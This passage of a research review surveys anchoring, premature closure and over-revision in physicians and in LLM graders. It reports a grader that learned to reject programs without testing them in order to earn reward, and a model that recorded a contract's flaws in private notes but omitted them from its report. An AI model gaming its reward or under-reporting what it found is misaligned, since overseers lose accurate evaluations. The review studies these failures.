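In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) studied real patients much like the breathless one with "heart failure" in the triage record. They examined 108,019 emergency visits at 104 US Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018, all by patients who already had a diagnosis of heart failure and arrived short of breath. A triage nurse entered the reason for each visit before the physician saw the patient, and in 4.1% of visits that reason mentioned heart failure. The researchers looked at whether physicians tested for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung that also causes breathlessness.

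The researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients and compared visits to the same physician. Physicians tested 8.8% of patients whose label mentioned heart failure and 13.4% of the others, a reduction of about a third. When they did test labelled patients, it was 15.5 minutes later on average. They also ordered the blood test for heart failure more often, in 78.0% of labelled visits compared with 71.1% of the others.

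Ly and colleagues checked whether labelled patients were tested less because they were less likely to have a clot. Within 30 days, physicians had diagnosed embolisms at nearly the same rate in both groups, 1.2% with the label and 1.1% without. But during the emergency visit itself, they had diagnosed an embolism in only 0.08% of labelled patients, compared with 0.23% of the others. Most likely, clots were about as common in both groups, and physicians found them later when the label mentioned heart failure.

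The comparison of 30-day rates rests on few cases. At the unadjusted rate of 1.0%, the approximately 4,400 labelled visits led to roughly 44 embolism diagnoses, and physicians made about two of those in the emergency department. The 95% interval for the difference in 30-day rates is 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the labelled patients' risk could have been a fifth lower. That would justify some, but perhaps not all, of the reduction in testing.

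The design also leaves room for confounding, because nurses did not assign labels at random. Labelled patients had lived with heart failure for longer, had more recent admissions for it and had fewer risk factors for clots. The analysis adjusts for these differences but not for facts missing from the data, such as swelling in both legs, coughing up blood, or a nurse's memory of the same patient arriving with the same problem last month. Patients may also have told both the nurse and the physician that their heart trouble had returned. In that case the patient's account influenced the physician, and the label only recorded it. Ly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also do not know whether the delays harmed anyone.

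Despite the paper's title, the pattern of tests suggests more than anchoring. Physicians looked less for a clot and more for heart failure, which is a sign of confirmation bias by Martínez and Martínez's criterion.

### A right, a wrong or no earlier diagnosis

In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) removed the confounding by randomly assigning medical students and physicians to one of three versions of a scenario. Participants assessed a mannequin with a simulated heart attack, voiced by an experienced physician in another room. They all heard that the patient had phoned a family doctor about chest pain and breathlessness. The versions differed only in whether the family doctor had concluded that it was a medical emergency of unstated cause, a heart attack, or a pulmonary embolism. Participants had four minutes, or five if they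 had heard the wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, and then gave their own diagnosis.

| | No earlier diagnosis | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who diagnosed a heart attack | 48 of 52 (92%) | 49 of 52 (94%) | 14 of 52 (27%) |
| Students who diagnosed an embolism | 2% | 2% | 60% |
| Students who diagnosed a heart attack or ordered a full ECG | 98% | 96% | 54% |
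| Physicians who diagnosed a heart attack | 20 of 21 (95%) | not tested | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Physicians who diagnosed a heart attack or ordered a full ECG | 100% | not tested | 91% |

The wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points among students and 30 among physicians. The ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, would probably have revealed the mistake, and nearly all the physicians either ordered one or had the right diagnosis anyway. Experience therefore seems to have protected patients better than the diagnoses alone suggest. The estimate for physicians is rough because Meyer and colleagues stopped that part of the trial at a planned interim check, with 44 of about 80 intended participants. Trials that stop early because of a clear difference tend to exaggerate it.

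Being given the right diagnosis hardly helped, since over 90% of students reached it on their own. An earlier verdict adds little when a judge is already accurate, and it can make the judge much less accurate when it is wrong.

Participants had some reason to trust the family doctor, so part of the movement was legitimate. But if asked, the patient would have given evidence against an embolism, describing a pressing pain that spread to the left elbow and neck and denying any cough, swollen leg or recent travel. Students who had heard the wrong diagnosis typically asked only one question specific to embolism. They asked no more questions overall than the control group, although they had an extra minute. Twenty-two of the 52 requested a blood test for clots, which nobody in the control group did. Only one gave aspirin, compared with nine in the control group.

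Meyer and colleagues attribute the errors to anchoring, confirmation bias, premature closure and framing. The trial is strong evidence that a wrong earlier diagnosis causes wrong later ones, but it can't show how much each of these mechanisms contributed.

### Eight graders and a random earlier score

The main experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues resembles the simulator trial, but has no equivalent of the group that heard the right diagnosis. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 for 20 competent but not exceptional texts, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. They screened the texts and then kept them fixed. Eight graders scored each text from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0, under three conditions: no history in the prompt, a label calling the text a revision, or a full history, which added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a random prior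 score below the pass mark to that label. The researchers tested each grader at four randomness settings and ran every combination of grader, text, condition and setting 100 times. Of the 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

| Grader | Change in mean score with full history | 95% interval | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
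| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

For seven of the eight graders, scores fell by more than the uncertainty from the choice of texts could explain, though only narrowly for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The last two changes in acceptance are compatible with no effect. Within the Llama family, scores moved most for the smallest model and least for the middle one, so the effect did not consistently shrink with size. Gemma-2-9B's mean score fell by only 0.07, but its acceptance rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, presumably because many of its scores were close to the 4.0 threshold.

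The wide interval for Claude-4.5-Sonnet means that its shift varied a lot from text to text. This is the experiment's main statistical weakness. The many calls give precise averages for these 20 texts, but each task had only one answer, so the results are much weaker evidence of how graders would treat other work.

Averaged over the graders, the score fell by 0.34 for factual answers, 0.32 for summaries and 0.28 for creative writing, but by only 0.05 for code review. Perhaps code gives a grader firmer evidence to base a score on. The randomness setting made no clear difference.

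The ceiling of 5 can't fully explain the drop in scores, because scores also fell for texts that had room to rise. Kapetanovic and colleagues checked the 60 combinations of grader and text whose mean score without history was at least 3.0 and below 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23.

### Whether the size of the old score matters

If graders average the old score with their own, a prior score of 3.9 should distort the new score less than a prior score of 1.0. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this on a creative-writing task where GPT-4.1 had shown a large effect. GPT-4.1's interface reveals the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, so the researchers could see how close the model was to choosing a different digit.

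Without history, the digit 5 had a probability of 93% and the digit 4 had 7%. With the full history, the digit 4 had a probability of almost 100%, whether the prior score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The researchers describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of a failing score matters more than its size. The mean score was 5.00 without history, 4.80 with only the revision label and 4.36 with the full history.

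That reading is less certain than it seems, because the probe followed only the digit before the decimal point. To bring 5.00 down to 4.36 by averaging, GPT-4.1 would have to give these prior scores a weight of about 0.25. Its new scores would then range from about 4.0 to 4.7 depending on the prior score. Nearly all would begin with a 4, so the probe would have missed most of this variation.

Another result in the same paper suggests that the size of the earlier score can matter. On a summary that the researchers used to test remedies, GPT-4.1's score rose by 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. A grader that averaged the prior score with its own reading, giving the prior score a weight of 0.27, would have marked the summary down by 0.47 points on average. GPT-4.1 marked it down by 0.43, close to what such averaging would produce. Neither a warning to ignore the history nor step-by-step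 reasoning reduced the overall fall on that summary.

The researchers repeated the probe on three Llama models. The smallest partly reproduced GPT-4.1's pattern, with a fall of 0.12, and the two larger ones barely reacted. The probe used too few texts to settle whether the presence of an earlier score or its size causes the effect.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The compliance data cover verdicts instead of scores and include human labels as a standard. GPT-4.1 rechecked 441 marketing messages that a smaller model had labeled, 222 of them wrongly. It corrected 48 of the wrong labels (21.6%) when it couldn't see the smaller model's labels and 51 when the prompt added only the revision label, but only 25 (11.3%) when it saw the smaller model's wrong label.

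For the 219 messages that the smaller model had labelled correctly, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the supplied wrong label on 17 (10.2%) of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without an earlier verdict.

The smaller model's real mistakes swayed GPT-4.1 much more than random wrong labels did. GPT-4.1 agreed with the real mistakes on 146 messages when it had not seen them and on 181 when it had, a gain of 35 out of a possible 76. With the random wrong labels, the gain was only 16 out of a possible 194. GPT-4.1 evidently did not follow labels blindly, and it seems to have been easier to mislead when the wrong answer was plausible.

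The researchers never showed GPT-4.1 a correct earlier label, although about half the labels in the real pipeline were correct. If seeing correct labels influenced GPT-4.1 as strongly as seeing the real mistakes did, it would keep about 24 of the 52 correct labels that it overturned when it could not see them. That would offset the 23 lost corrections. Showing the earlier label might therefore leave overall accuracy about the same, and the experiment can't establish that it makes the pipeline worse. The experiment does show that a second check catches about half as many of the first check's mistakes when it sees the first label as when it doesn't, and catching those mistakes is usually the reason for having a second check.

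A wrong earlier verdict lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 8 points here and lowered the physicians' accuracy in the simulator by 30. This difference doesn't show that the model is more resistant to anchoring, because the physicians had a different task. They had to think of each question under time pressure, and the wrong diagnosis affected which questions they asked, while GPT-4.1 had the evidence in its prompt from the start.

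### What the grader experiments leave open

The random scores in the main experiment looked genuine, which is one problem. The experiment also can't show which part of the history caused the shift, because the full history supplied a score, added an attempt number and changed the prompt's layout all at once, and no condition contained an irrelevant number.

Work outside grading partly fills that gap. Huang and colleagues tested eleven models on two kinds of factual question. In one, the model first had to state whether the answer was higher or lower than a given value. In the other, an irrelevant sentence came first, such as one about a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. GPT-4o showed clear anchoring on 37% of the higher-or-lower questions and 13% of those with an irrelevant number. For DeepSeek-R1, one of the eight graders above, the figures were 32%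 and 15%. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of question had different thresholds for a clear effect. It suggests that irrelevant numbers influence capable models, but less than numbers that appear to bear on the question, and that a file size of 3.2 megabytes would probably bias a grader less than a prior score of 3.2.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) included the control that the grader experiment lacks. They put a slot-machine number before each question and compared the models' estimates with those given when Xs of the same token length replaced the number. All four models' estimates moved towards the number. For the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, low numbers lowered the average estimate by 14% of the range of possible answers and high numbers raised it by 20%. For the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B,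 the figures were 6% and 2%. A grading experiment could use the same control by replacing the digits of the prior score with Xs.

The other missing condition is a high prior score. Kapetanovic and colleagues modelled a gate, where every prior score is a failing one, but a grader that rewards every draft during training could easily be given a 4.6 from the previous round. Without high prior scores, the data fit equally well with a grader that moves towards any prior score and one that scores work more harshly because it has already failed. Giving the grader a prior score of 4.8 for a text that would otherwise get 4.0 would distinguish the two, because only anchoring would raise the score. The upward shifts that Owusu and colleagues found make a rise plausible, but they come from factual questions and much smaller models.

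The eight graders are also no longer among the strongest models, and nobody seems to have published a replication on their successors. Older evidence is too mixed to extrapolate from reliably. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reported that numerical hints consistently shifted the answers of the stronger models it tested, whereas Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and least in those that reason at length before answering. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), replacing a grader with a newer version can raise or lower scores and change the ranking of the graded work. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more recent models on a related question, whether a model grows more confident as it builds on its own earlier answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro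 hardly changed. Developers will have to test a current grader to find out whether it anchors on prior scores.

### Revision histories, rubrics and reference answers

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of graders, examined a related problem called refinement-aware bias. This is a change in a grader's score when it is told that an answer is a refined version. Six models scored refined answers to 500 questions, once alone and once with the refinement history. With the history, average scores rose for four models and fell for two, by between 1% and 6%. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's average rose from 8.31 to 8.45, and GPT-4o's fell from 7.44 to 7.20.

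Changes this small could be partly noise, since the comparison doesn't include a measure of how much scores vary between repeat runs. Seeing the original answer may also give a grader a legitimate basis for comparison. The shifts may have had no consistent direction because this history, unlike the one in Kapetanovic and colleagues' prompts, included no failing score. Ye and colleagues noticed that graders never mentioned the refinement when explaining their scores, so reading those explanations is a poor way to detect the bias. In a real loop, the text changes along with the history. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) addresses this by separately measuring how context from other models changes a revised answer and how it changes that answer's rating.

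A grader can also anchor on its own scores within a single reading. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance in one reply. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts' scores. A high correlation doesn't prove anchoring, because a general impression of the summary could raise or lower every score together. Changing the order of the criteria gives stronger evidence. GPT-3.5-Turbo's coherence scores had a rank correlation with experts' scores of 0.40 when it scored coherence first and 0.37 when it scored coherence last. The drop is modest, and a grader that receives one criterion per call avoids it. If a grader scores all five criteria for the resubmitted essay in one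 reply, a high mark for the thesis might raise the mark for evidence, even if the grader has no record of the first draft.

Scored reference answers have a similar effect. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five graders a reference answer with a mark attached. When the mark was between 1 and 4, several of the graders tended to give the new answer a similar mark. A reference answer with full marks also changed between 35% and 49% of scores compared with having no reference, but generally brought them closer to human scores. It can therefore be worth including a good example with its mark, but a middling example may pull scores towards the middle.

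### Where the pull arises inside a model

A few researchers have looked for the source of anchoring inside the models. A common method is to run a model with and without the anchor, copy some of its internal activity from one run into the other, and see which copies change the answer. Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B on ten questions and found that the anchor had its effect mainly in the early layers, the first stages of processing. Owusu and colleagues used a related method on four models and found the effect concentrated in the early layers of the Llama models and the middle to late layers of the Qwen models. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) also found wide variation among six open models. A bigger shift in a model's answers did not always come with a bigger contribution from the anchor on a separate measure of influence.

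Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman in which models with low confidence were easy to anchor even when they were accurate, while confidently wrong models could resist. If graders behave the same way, an old score will have the most influence on the grading of borderline work, where the verdict is most likely to change. Owusu and colleagues also found that low and high anchors worked through largely the same internal pathways within each model, which is some reason to expect a high prior score to inflate the next one. Those pathways transferred less well between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, so a developer who suppressed them in one version of a grader would need to check the result again after further training.

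## Premature closure: settling before the evidence is in

Hiding the earlier score does not help a grader that stops reading too soon. Premature closure means ending the search for evidence too early, whereas anchoring is a fault in how a judge weighs the evidence. Either can occur without the other. A grader that has never seen an earlier score can still pass an essay because it has footnotes, without opening the sources they cite. Conversely, the grader that gave the revised essay 3.7 might have opened every source, in which case only the old score distorted the result.

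An anchor can also cause premature closure. In the emergency departments that Ly and colleagues studied, physicians ordered fewer tests for a clot when the triage label mentioned heart failure. An earlier verdict may therefore cut short the search for evidence as well as bias how the evidence is interpreted.

### Judging a stop without hindsight

Reviewers usually identify premature closure after something has gone wrong, when they already know the right answer. That makes the label suspect, because stopping early is often the right decision but always looks premature to someone who studies only the failures. A physician who treats a typical case without ordering a scan, for example, saves time and spares the patient radiation, but will occasionally be wrong.

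A fairer test asks whether, at the moment of stopping, the expected value of the next piece of evidence was greater than its cost. If wrong passes and wrong fails are equally bad, the value of a check is

(risk of a wrong verdict now) − (expected risk of a wrong verdict after the check).

Suppose a grader is 85% confident that an essay's sources support its claims and is about to pass it. If the grader opened the sources, it would flag a problem 80% of the time when they don't support the claims and 5% of the time when they do. Passing the essay now carries a 15% risk of error. After the check, the grader would miss bad sources with probability 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 and wrongly fail a good essay with probability 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, for a total risk of 7.25%. The check reduces the risk by 7.75 percentage points, so stopping is premature if doing the check is less than 7.75% as bad as giving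 a wrong verdict.

At 98% confidence, the same check is worth nothing on its own. A false alarm (0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049) would be more likely than a true one (0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016), so the grader should pass the essay whatever the check shows. Stopping is then justified even if this essay is one of the bad 2%. However, an alarm could prompt a second, independent check. Two alarms would justify failing the essay, and planning for both checks reduces the risk of a wrong decision from 2% to just under 1%. The value of a check should therefore include the value of any follow-up it could prompt.

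The test also depends on well-founded confidence, since an overconfident grader will wrongly conclude that further checks are worthless. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat the choice between acting and gathering evidence as a matter of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its performance. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 misjudged when it needed a tool, so it made some wasted calls and missed some useful ones.

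### Certainty and search among family physicians

Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether showing physicians a list of possible diagnoses early would keep them considering alternatives, in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. In each of three online experiments, family physicians in England read a short description of a patient, gave a first diagnosis and rated their certainty from 0 to 10.

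In the first experiment, 194 physicians each saw one case with a list of suggestions and one without, then received further, ambiguous findings. They changed their diagnosis in 50.0% of cases with the list and 46.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment, with 248 physicians, also measured how much more information they sought. They could request up to seven more items, one at a time, and asked for 4.37 on average with the list and 4.16 without, again no significant difference.

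Initial certainty was a much better predictor. In the second experiment, each extra point of certainty was associated with about 8% fewer requests and about 32% lower odds of changing the diagnosis. Both patterns appeared again in the third experiment. In the first experiment, more certain physicians also changed their diagnoses less often.

The list may even have reassured some physicians. In the second experiment, those who saw it rated deliberately neutral information as more supportive of their first diagnosis, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected. For the third experiment, the researchers recruited new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. These physicians changed their diagnosis in 18.9% of cases, compared with 9.4% when the list included the most likely diagnosis and 18.0% when there was no list. Removing that diagnosis therefore undid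 the reassurance, but it didn't make physicians more willing to change their minds than they were without a list.

Physicians who were more certain searched less, which may be reasonable if their certainty was justified. Certainty was not randomised in these experiments, so they cannot establish that it caused physicians to search less. The optional items were designed to have little diagnostic value, so physicians who skipped them lost little. But physicians could not know that in advance, and a heart tracing or a family history can easily matter. Kourtidis and colleagues cite other studies in which physicians' confidence did not match their accuracy. If that was also true here, some of these physicians stopped too soon.

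### Language models that answer anyway

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 3 on multiple-choice medical questions from two sets, MedQA and AfriMed-QA. They removed the correct option from half of the questions and let the models abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose a wrong answer on 55% to 81% of the altered MedQA questions and 53% to 82% of the altered AfriMed-QA questions, depending on the model.

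The models received a safety prompt to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct. Their average rate of answering anyway fell from about 70% to 48% on both sets. Grok 3 improved most, from 75% to 29% on MedQA, but it became less accurate on questions that still had a right answer, while the other four models lost only about one percentage point on those.

This design measures something slightly different from stopping a search, because the models had no further evidence to request, and a model could have worked out the diagnosis but failed to reject a list that omitted it. The open-ended part of the study is closer, because models could ask for more detail. Across 861 health questions, they gave inappropriate direct answers 30% of the time on average. Among questions that lacked context, the rate was 73% to 96% for those that physicians had marked as low-risk,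 but only 5% to 36% for those that might be urgent. On 191 queries written to provoke unsafe advice, it was 59% to 91%. The safety prompt reduced the overall rate on the health questions by 4 to 8 percentage points and the rate on the provocative queries by about 9 to 20, but every model still answered more than 50% of the provocative queries inappropriately. GPT-5.4 labeled these results, although it was also one of the models tested. Its labels agreed well, but far from perfectly, with those of a second model judge.

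*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the value of more evidence against the burden of getting it. The researchers divided 1,050 published case reports into about 26 pieces of evidence each and revealed the pieces one at a time. After each piece, the model either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses, which ended the case. Three other models had independently marked the earliest point at which the evidence singled out one diagnosis, and the researchers kept only cases where all three agreed. A correct guess before that point still counted as premature, so the measure doesn't depend on whether the diagnosis turned out to be right. Waiting carried no penalty, so any piece of evidence that might change the diagnosis was worth waiting for.

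All nine models in the main experiment closed some cases early, from 15.8% for Kimi-K2.5 to 99.1% for the small Qwen3-8B. Feng and colleagues took the cases that each model had closed early with a wrong diagnosis and showed the model the evidence up to the point where it was sufficient for a diagnosis, without the model's earlier answer. In 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model, it now gave the right diagnosis the highest probability. The models had often stopped before seeing evidence that could have led them to the right answer.

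Preventing early answers improved the final diagnoses too. When the researchers blocked every answer until the evidence was sufficient, accuracy rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points on the cases that models had originally closed early. Between 33% and 51% of these cases went from wrong to right, and only 2% to 6% went from right to wrong.

Another experiment supports treating stopping too early and weighing evidence badly as separate faults. Feng and colleagues shuffled the evidence that came before the point of sufficiency. When a model reached that point in both orders, its beliefs were usually almost the same, but the final outcomes differed in up to 20.6% of comparisons. Longer reasoning didn't help, as seven models closed 94% to 99.7% of cases early with it switched on, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on the cases it answered fell from 70.5% to 28.5%. Asking a grader to write its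 reasons before its score therefore doesn't guarantee a fuller search.

The early-closure rates are not very stable. For Kimi-K2.6, the paper reports 17.0% in one comparison and 49.6% in another. Blocking early answers also required knowing when the evidence was sufficient, which nobody knows in practice. Feng and colleagues built a system that doesn't need this knowledge. It adds reference material, and a separate call to the same model reviews each proposed diagnosis, quoting the patient's record. Accuracy rose by 12.0 to 51.1 points across five models. Claude Opus 4.8, which gained the most, had the opposite problem. Without the system, it never gave a diagnosis in 59.8% of cases.

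In that study, the model received evidence without having to ask for it. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 20 complex blood-cancer cases and made them request each item of information. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds and 26% in the last, when genetic results mattered most for choosing treatment. Models that obtained more information were also more accurate overall (correlation 0.69), although stronger models may simply be better at both searching and diagnosing.

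The same study shows why counting cases of premature closure from written reasoning can be misleading. A model can coherently explain the evidence it has without mentioning a test it didn't order. The researchers found reasoning errors of any kind in only 8.8% of the evaluations they examined, and 91% of the reasoning met a standard for high quality.

### Graders that can run code or open files

Like these models, a grader with tools has to decide when to stop checking. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines such a grader as one that builds its verdict from explicit checks, such as opening a file or retrieving a document. If the grader stops too soon and awards full marks in the first round, the work never gets revised.

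*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most direct evidence. The researchers trained a grader to judge programs written for coding contests. The grader could run code and write its own tests, and it had to support most rejections with an input that would make the program fail. In one trial run, they rewarded it only for reaching the right verdict. Its tool use fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one, and the share of verdicts reached without any tool rose from 45% to over 70%. Its reward went up, but its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

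This grader settled too early on rejections because 85% of the training programs were faulty, so it could earn a good reward by rejecting programs without testing them. The researchers changed the reward so that a correct but unsupported rejection earned only 0.05 out of 1, and an input that broke the program earned another 0.75. A correct acceptance still earned full marks without any testing, because no number of passed tests can prove that a program is correct. Training with this reward raised accuracy on a mixed benchmark of good and bad programs from 71.4% to 87.4%.

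Pressure to be brief can also cut a search short. When Deng and colleagues penalised long responses throughout training, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and the grader's success rate at breaking faulty programs fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. They eventually applied the penalty only in alternating phases.

Tools don't guarantee caution either. On two sets that contained only faulty programs, Qwen3.6-35B accepted 13% and 12% of the programs without tools but 28% and 33% with them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 27% on both sets to 34% and 37%. Perhaps the models accepted faulty programs because those programs had passed a few tests, much as seeing their own diagnosis on a list may have reassured the physicians, but the study doesn't establish this. Both models also broke more of the faulty programs when they had tools and became more accurate on the mixed benchmark, so they may have been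 rejecting programs too readily without tools.

The trained grader caught one faulty program by continuing to search after the program had passed every official test and given no wrong answers in the grader's own 2,000 random tests. The grader switched to examining running time, noticed a loop that would become extremely slow if many entries were identical, and broke the program with an input of 200,000 identical entries.

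Graders that only read code can also settle too early. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) examined the mistakes Claude Opus 4.5 made when it judged software changes without running the tests. Some were clear cases of premature closure, because the model assumed what a function did without fully tracing the code, despite instructions to do so. In other cases, it guessed a function's behaviour from its name because the source code was unavailable, which is harder to attribute to stopping early.

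Running a program once may not be enough to judge it. In *More with Less* (2026), a study of translating scientific code, a simple check accepted a program if it compiled, ran and produced the right output. A stricter review by a language model lowered the pass rates by 6.5% to 19.1%. Some of those rejections could be the reviewer's mistakes, so the figures don't directly count the bad programs that the simple check accepted.

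*OpenComputer* (2026) gave a grader selected screenshots of an agent's work on a computer and let it fetch more. The grader's verdicts matched human ones on 95 of 120 tasks, compared with 113 for a program that inspected the software's final state directly. The paper attributes the gap to partial evidence. The grader's errors would count as premature closure only where fetching more screenshots would have settled the question, and some facts about a program's state may not appear on screen at all.

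The evidence that fluent writing leads graders to skip checks is weaker. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), human examiners on a Polish legal exam found serious errors in answers that looked professionally drafted, and a model grader's marks differed substantially from theirs. The study used older models and doesn't show that fluent writing caused the difference.

### Stopping at the first flaw

Conventional testing software is often designed to stop early. Deng and colleagues note that the failure type reported by an online contest judge depends on the first test a program fails, and may not describe every fault. It is harder to establish whether model graders also stop early when asked for a full review.

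AI graders miss many defects. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into formal language, asked models to identify every defect in flawed items. On average, a model failed to find 64% of the defects in any of three attempts. The best models found every defect in about 40% of items, even when one successful attempt out of three was enough.

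A grader that misses a defect may have stopped searching early, but it may also have looked at the passage and failed to see the problem, or seen it and left it out. More searching would not have fixed two reported cases. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 accurately described a contract's flaws in its private notes and then didn't report them as defects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader noticed most of the problems in conversations with a sales agent, but its rubric had no suitable category for them, and it filed 113 of 114 under "brand voice".

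Logs of time and spending are better evidence of early stopping. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) had models audit code for safety flaws, with a budget of $10 for each audit. Three audits by an open model mostly repeated publicly known problems, found at most two others, and stopped within 19 minutes, having spent no more than $0.40. With fuller instructions, including a target number of findings, the same model found 14, 20 and 18 flaws that were not already public. The three short audits clearly fail the test of value against cost. But a target didn't help the closed model in the study, which was asked for at least 60 findings, filed 26 and stopped after 16 minutes.

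More searching is also not always worth the effort. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the most serious gap in descriptions of research ideas. Pooling up to five independent attempts only modestly improved the model's chances of finding the right gap, and the model then had trouble telling it from plausible alternatives.

### Checking only what failed last time

A grader with access to its earlier comments may check only the passages it criticised. This is mainly an inference from research on diagnosis. In Meyer and colleagues' simulator, medical students who heard a wrong diagnosis ordered tests that fitted it and missed signs of a heart attack. The closest test on models is *Cross-Context Review* (2026), in which a second review in the same conversation found 40% of factual errors, compared with 48% for a review in a new conversation. The second review found slightly more errors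 of context, 16% compared with 13%. The paper suggests that repeated review shifts attention from one type of error to another, but it didn't track individual errors between reviews, so it can't show whether the reviewer returned to the same passages.

### Five criteria and three drafts

The harm from stopping early is easiest to see in a revision loop. Suppose a grader applies the essay rubric from the first section to a different essay. It checks the criteria in order, stops at the first failure, and counts only the points earned before it. The first draft is good but badly organised. While fixing the structure, the writer loses the citations in the second draft, then cuts the reply to the strongest objection and muddles the prose in the third.

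| Criterion | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear thesis (5 points) | met | met | met |
| Structure (5) | not met | not met | met |
| Readable prose (6) | met | met | not met |
| Evidence for every claim (6) | met | not met | not met |
| Answer to the strongest objection (3) | met | met | not met |
| Score after a full check | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| Score when stopping at the first failure | 5 | 5 | 10 |
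| Criticism the writer receives | structure | structure | prose |

The essay's recorded score doubles even though its true score halves. The grader never reports that two drafts lack the evidence or that the objection goes unanswered. If the loop allows only three rounds, the writer never learns of either problem.

The grader makes 7 checks instead of 15 if it stops early. Whether stopping is premature depends on how the developer uses the result. If an essay must meet every criterion to pass, the first failure settles the verdict. But the later checks are useful if the developer also uses the score as a reward or sends the comments to the writer.

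A developer can ask a grader for a verdict on every criterion. The prompt template in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) requires a list with exactly one verdict and a brief reason for each criterion. This prevents the grader from leaving criteria out, but the grader could still give a verdict without examining the work.

A grader that rechecked only structure, the criterion it had criticised, would do even worse with this essay. It would reject the second draft and pass the third, which meets only two of the five criteria.

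## Over-revision: giving up a verdict that was right

A grader can check every source, reach the right verdict and still give it up. Over-revision means changing a judgement more than the new information warrants, and it happens in three ways. People may change a verdict on a second look without any new information, give contrary information too much weight, or let one striking recent case affect how they handle the next, unrelated one.

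A changed verdict doesn't by itself show any of these. The physician who switches from heart failure to a clot after seeing the clear X-ray and the swollen calf makes a large change, and is right to. Correction and backfire rates help separate such cases from over-revision, but even a backfire can be reasonable at the time, because good advisers are occasionally wrong. So when researchers deliberately give wrong advice, the backfire rate measures the harm that advice does, but it is weaker evidence that people weigh advice badly in general.

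### Correct diagnoses lost without any disagreement

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final diagnosis. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones, so the AI helped a great deal overall. But in 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the correct diagnosis that the clinician gave up.

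The clinician and the AI had agreed in 801 assessments, so the 33 losses are a rate of about 4%, which ordinary inconsistency between two readings of a difficult image might explain. Disagreement had a much stronger effect. The published counts imply that clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis about 30% of the time when the AI contradicted it, but the AI contradicted a correct diagnosis fewer than 50 times. More of the losses followed agreement only because agreement was so much more common.

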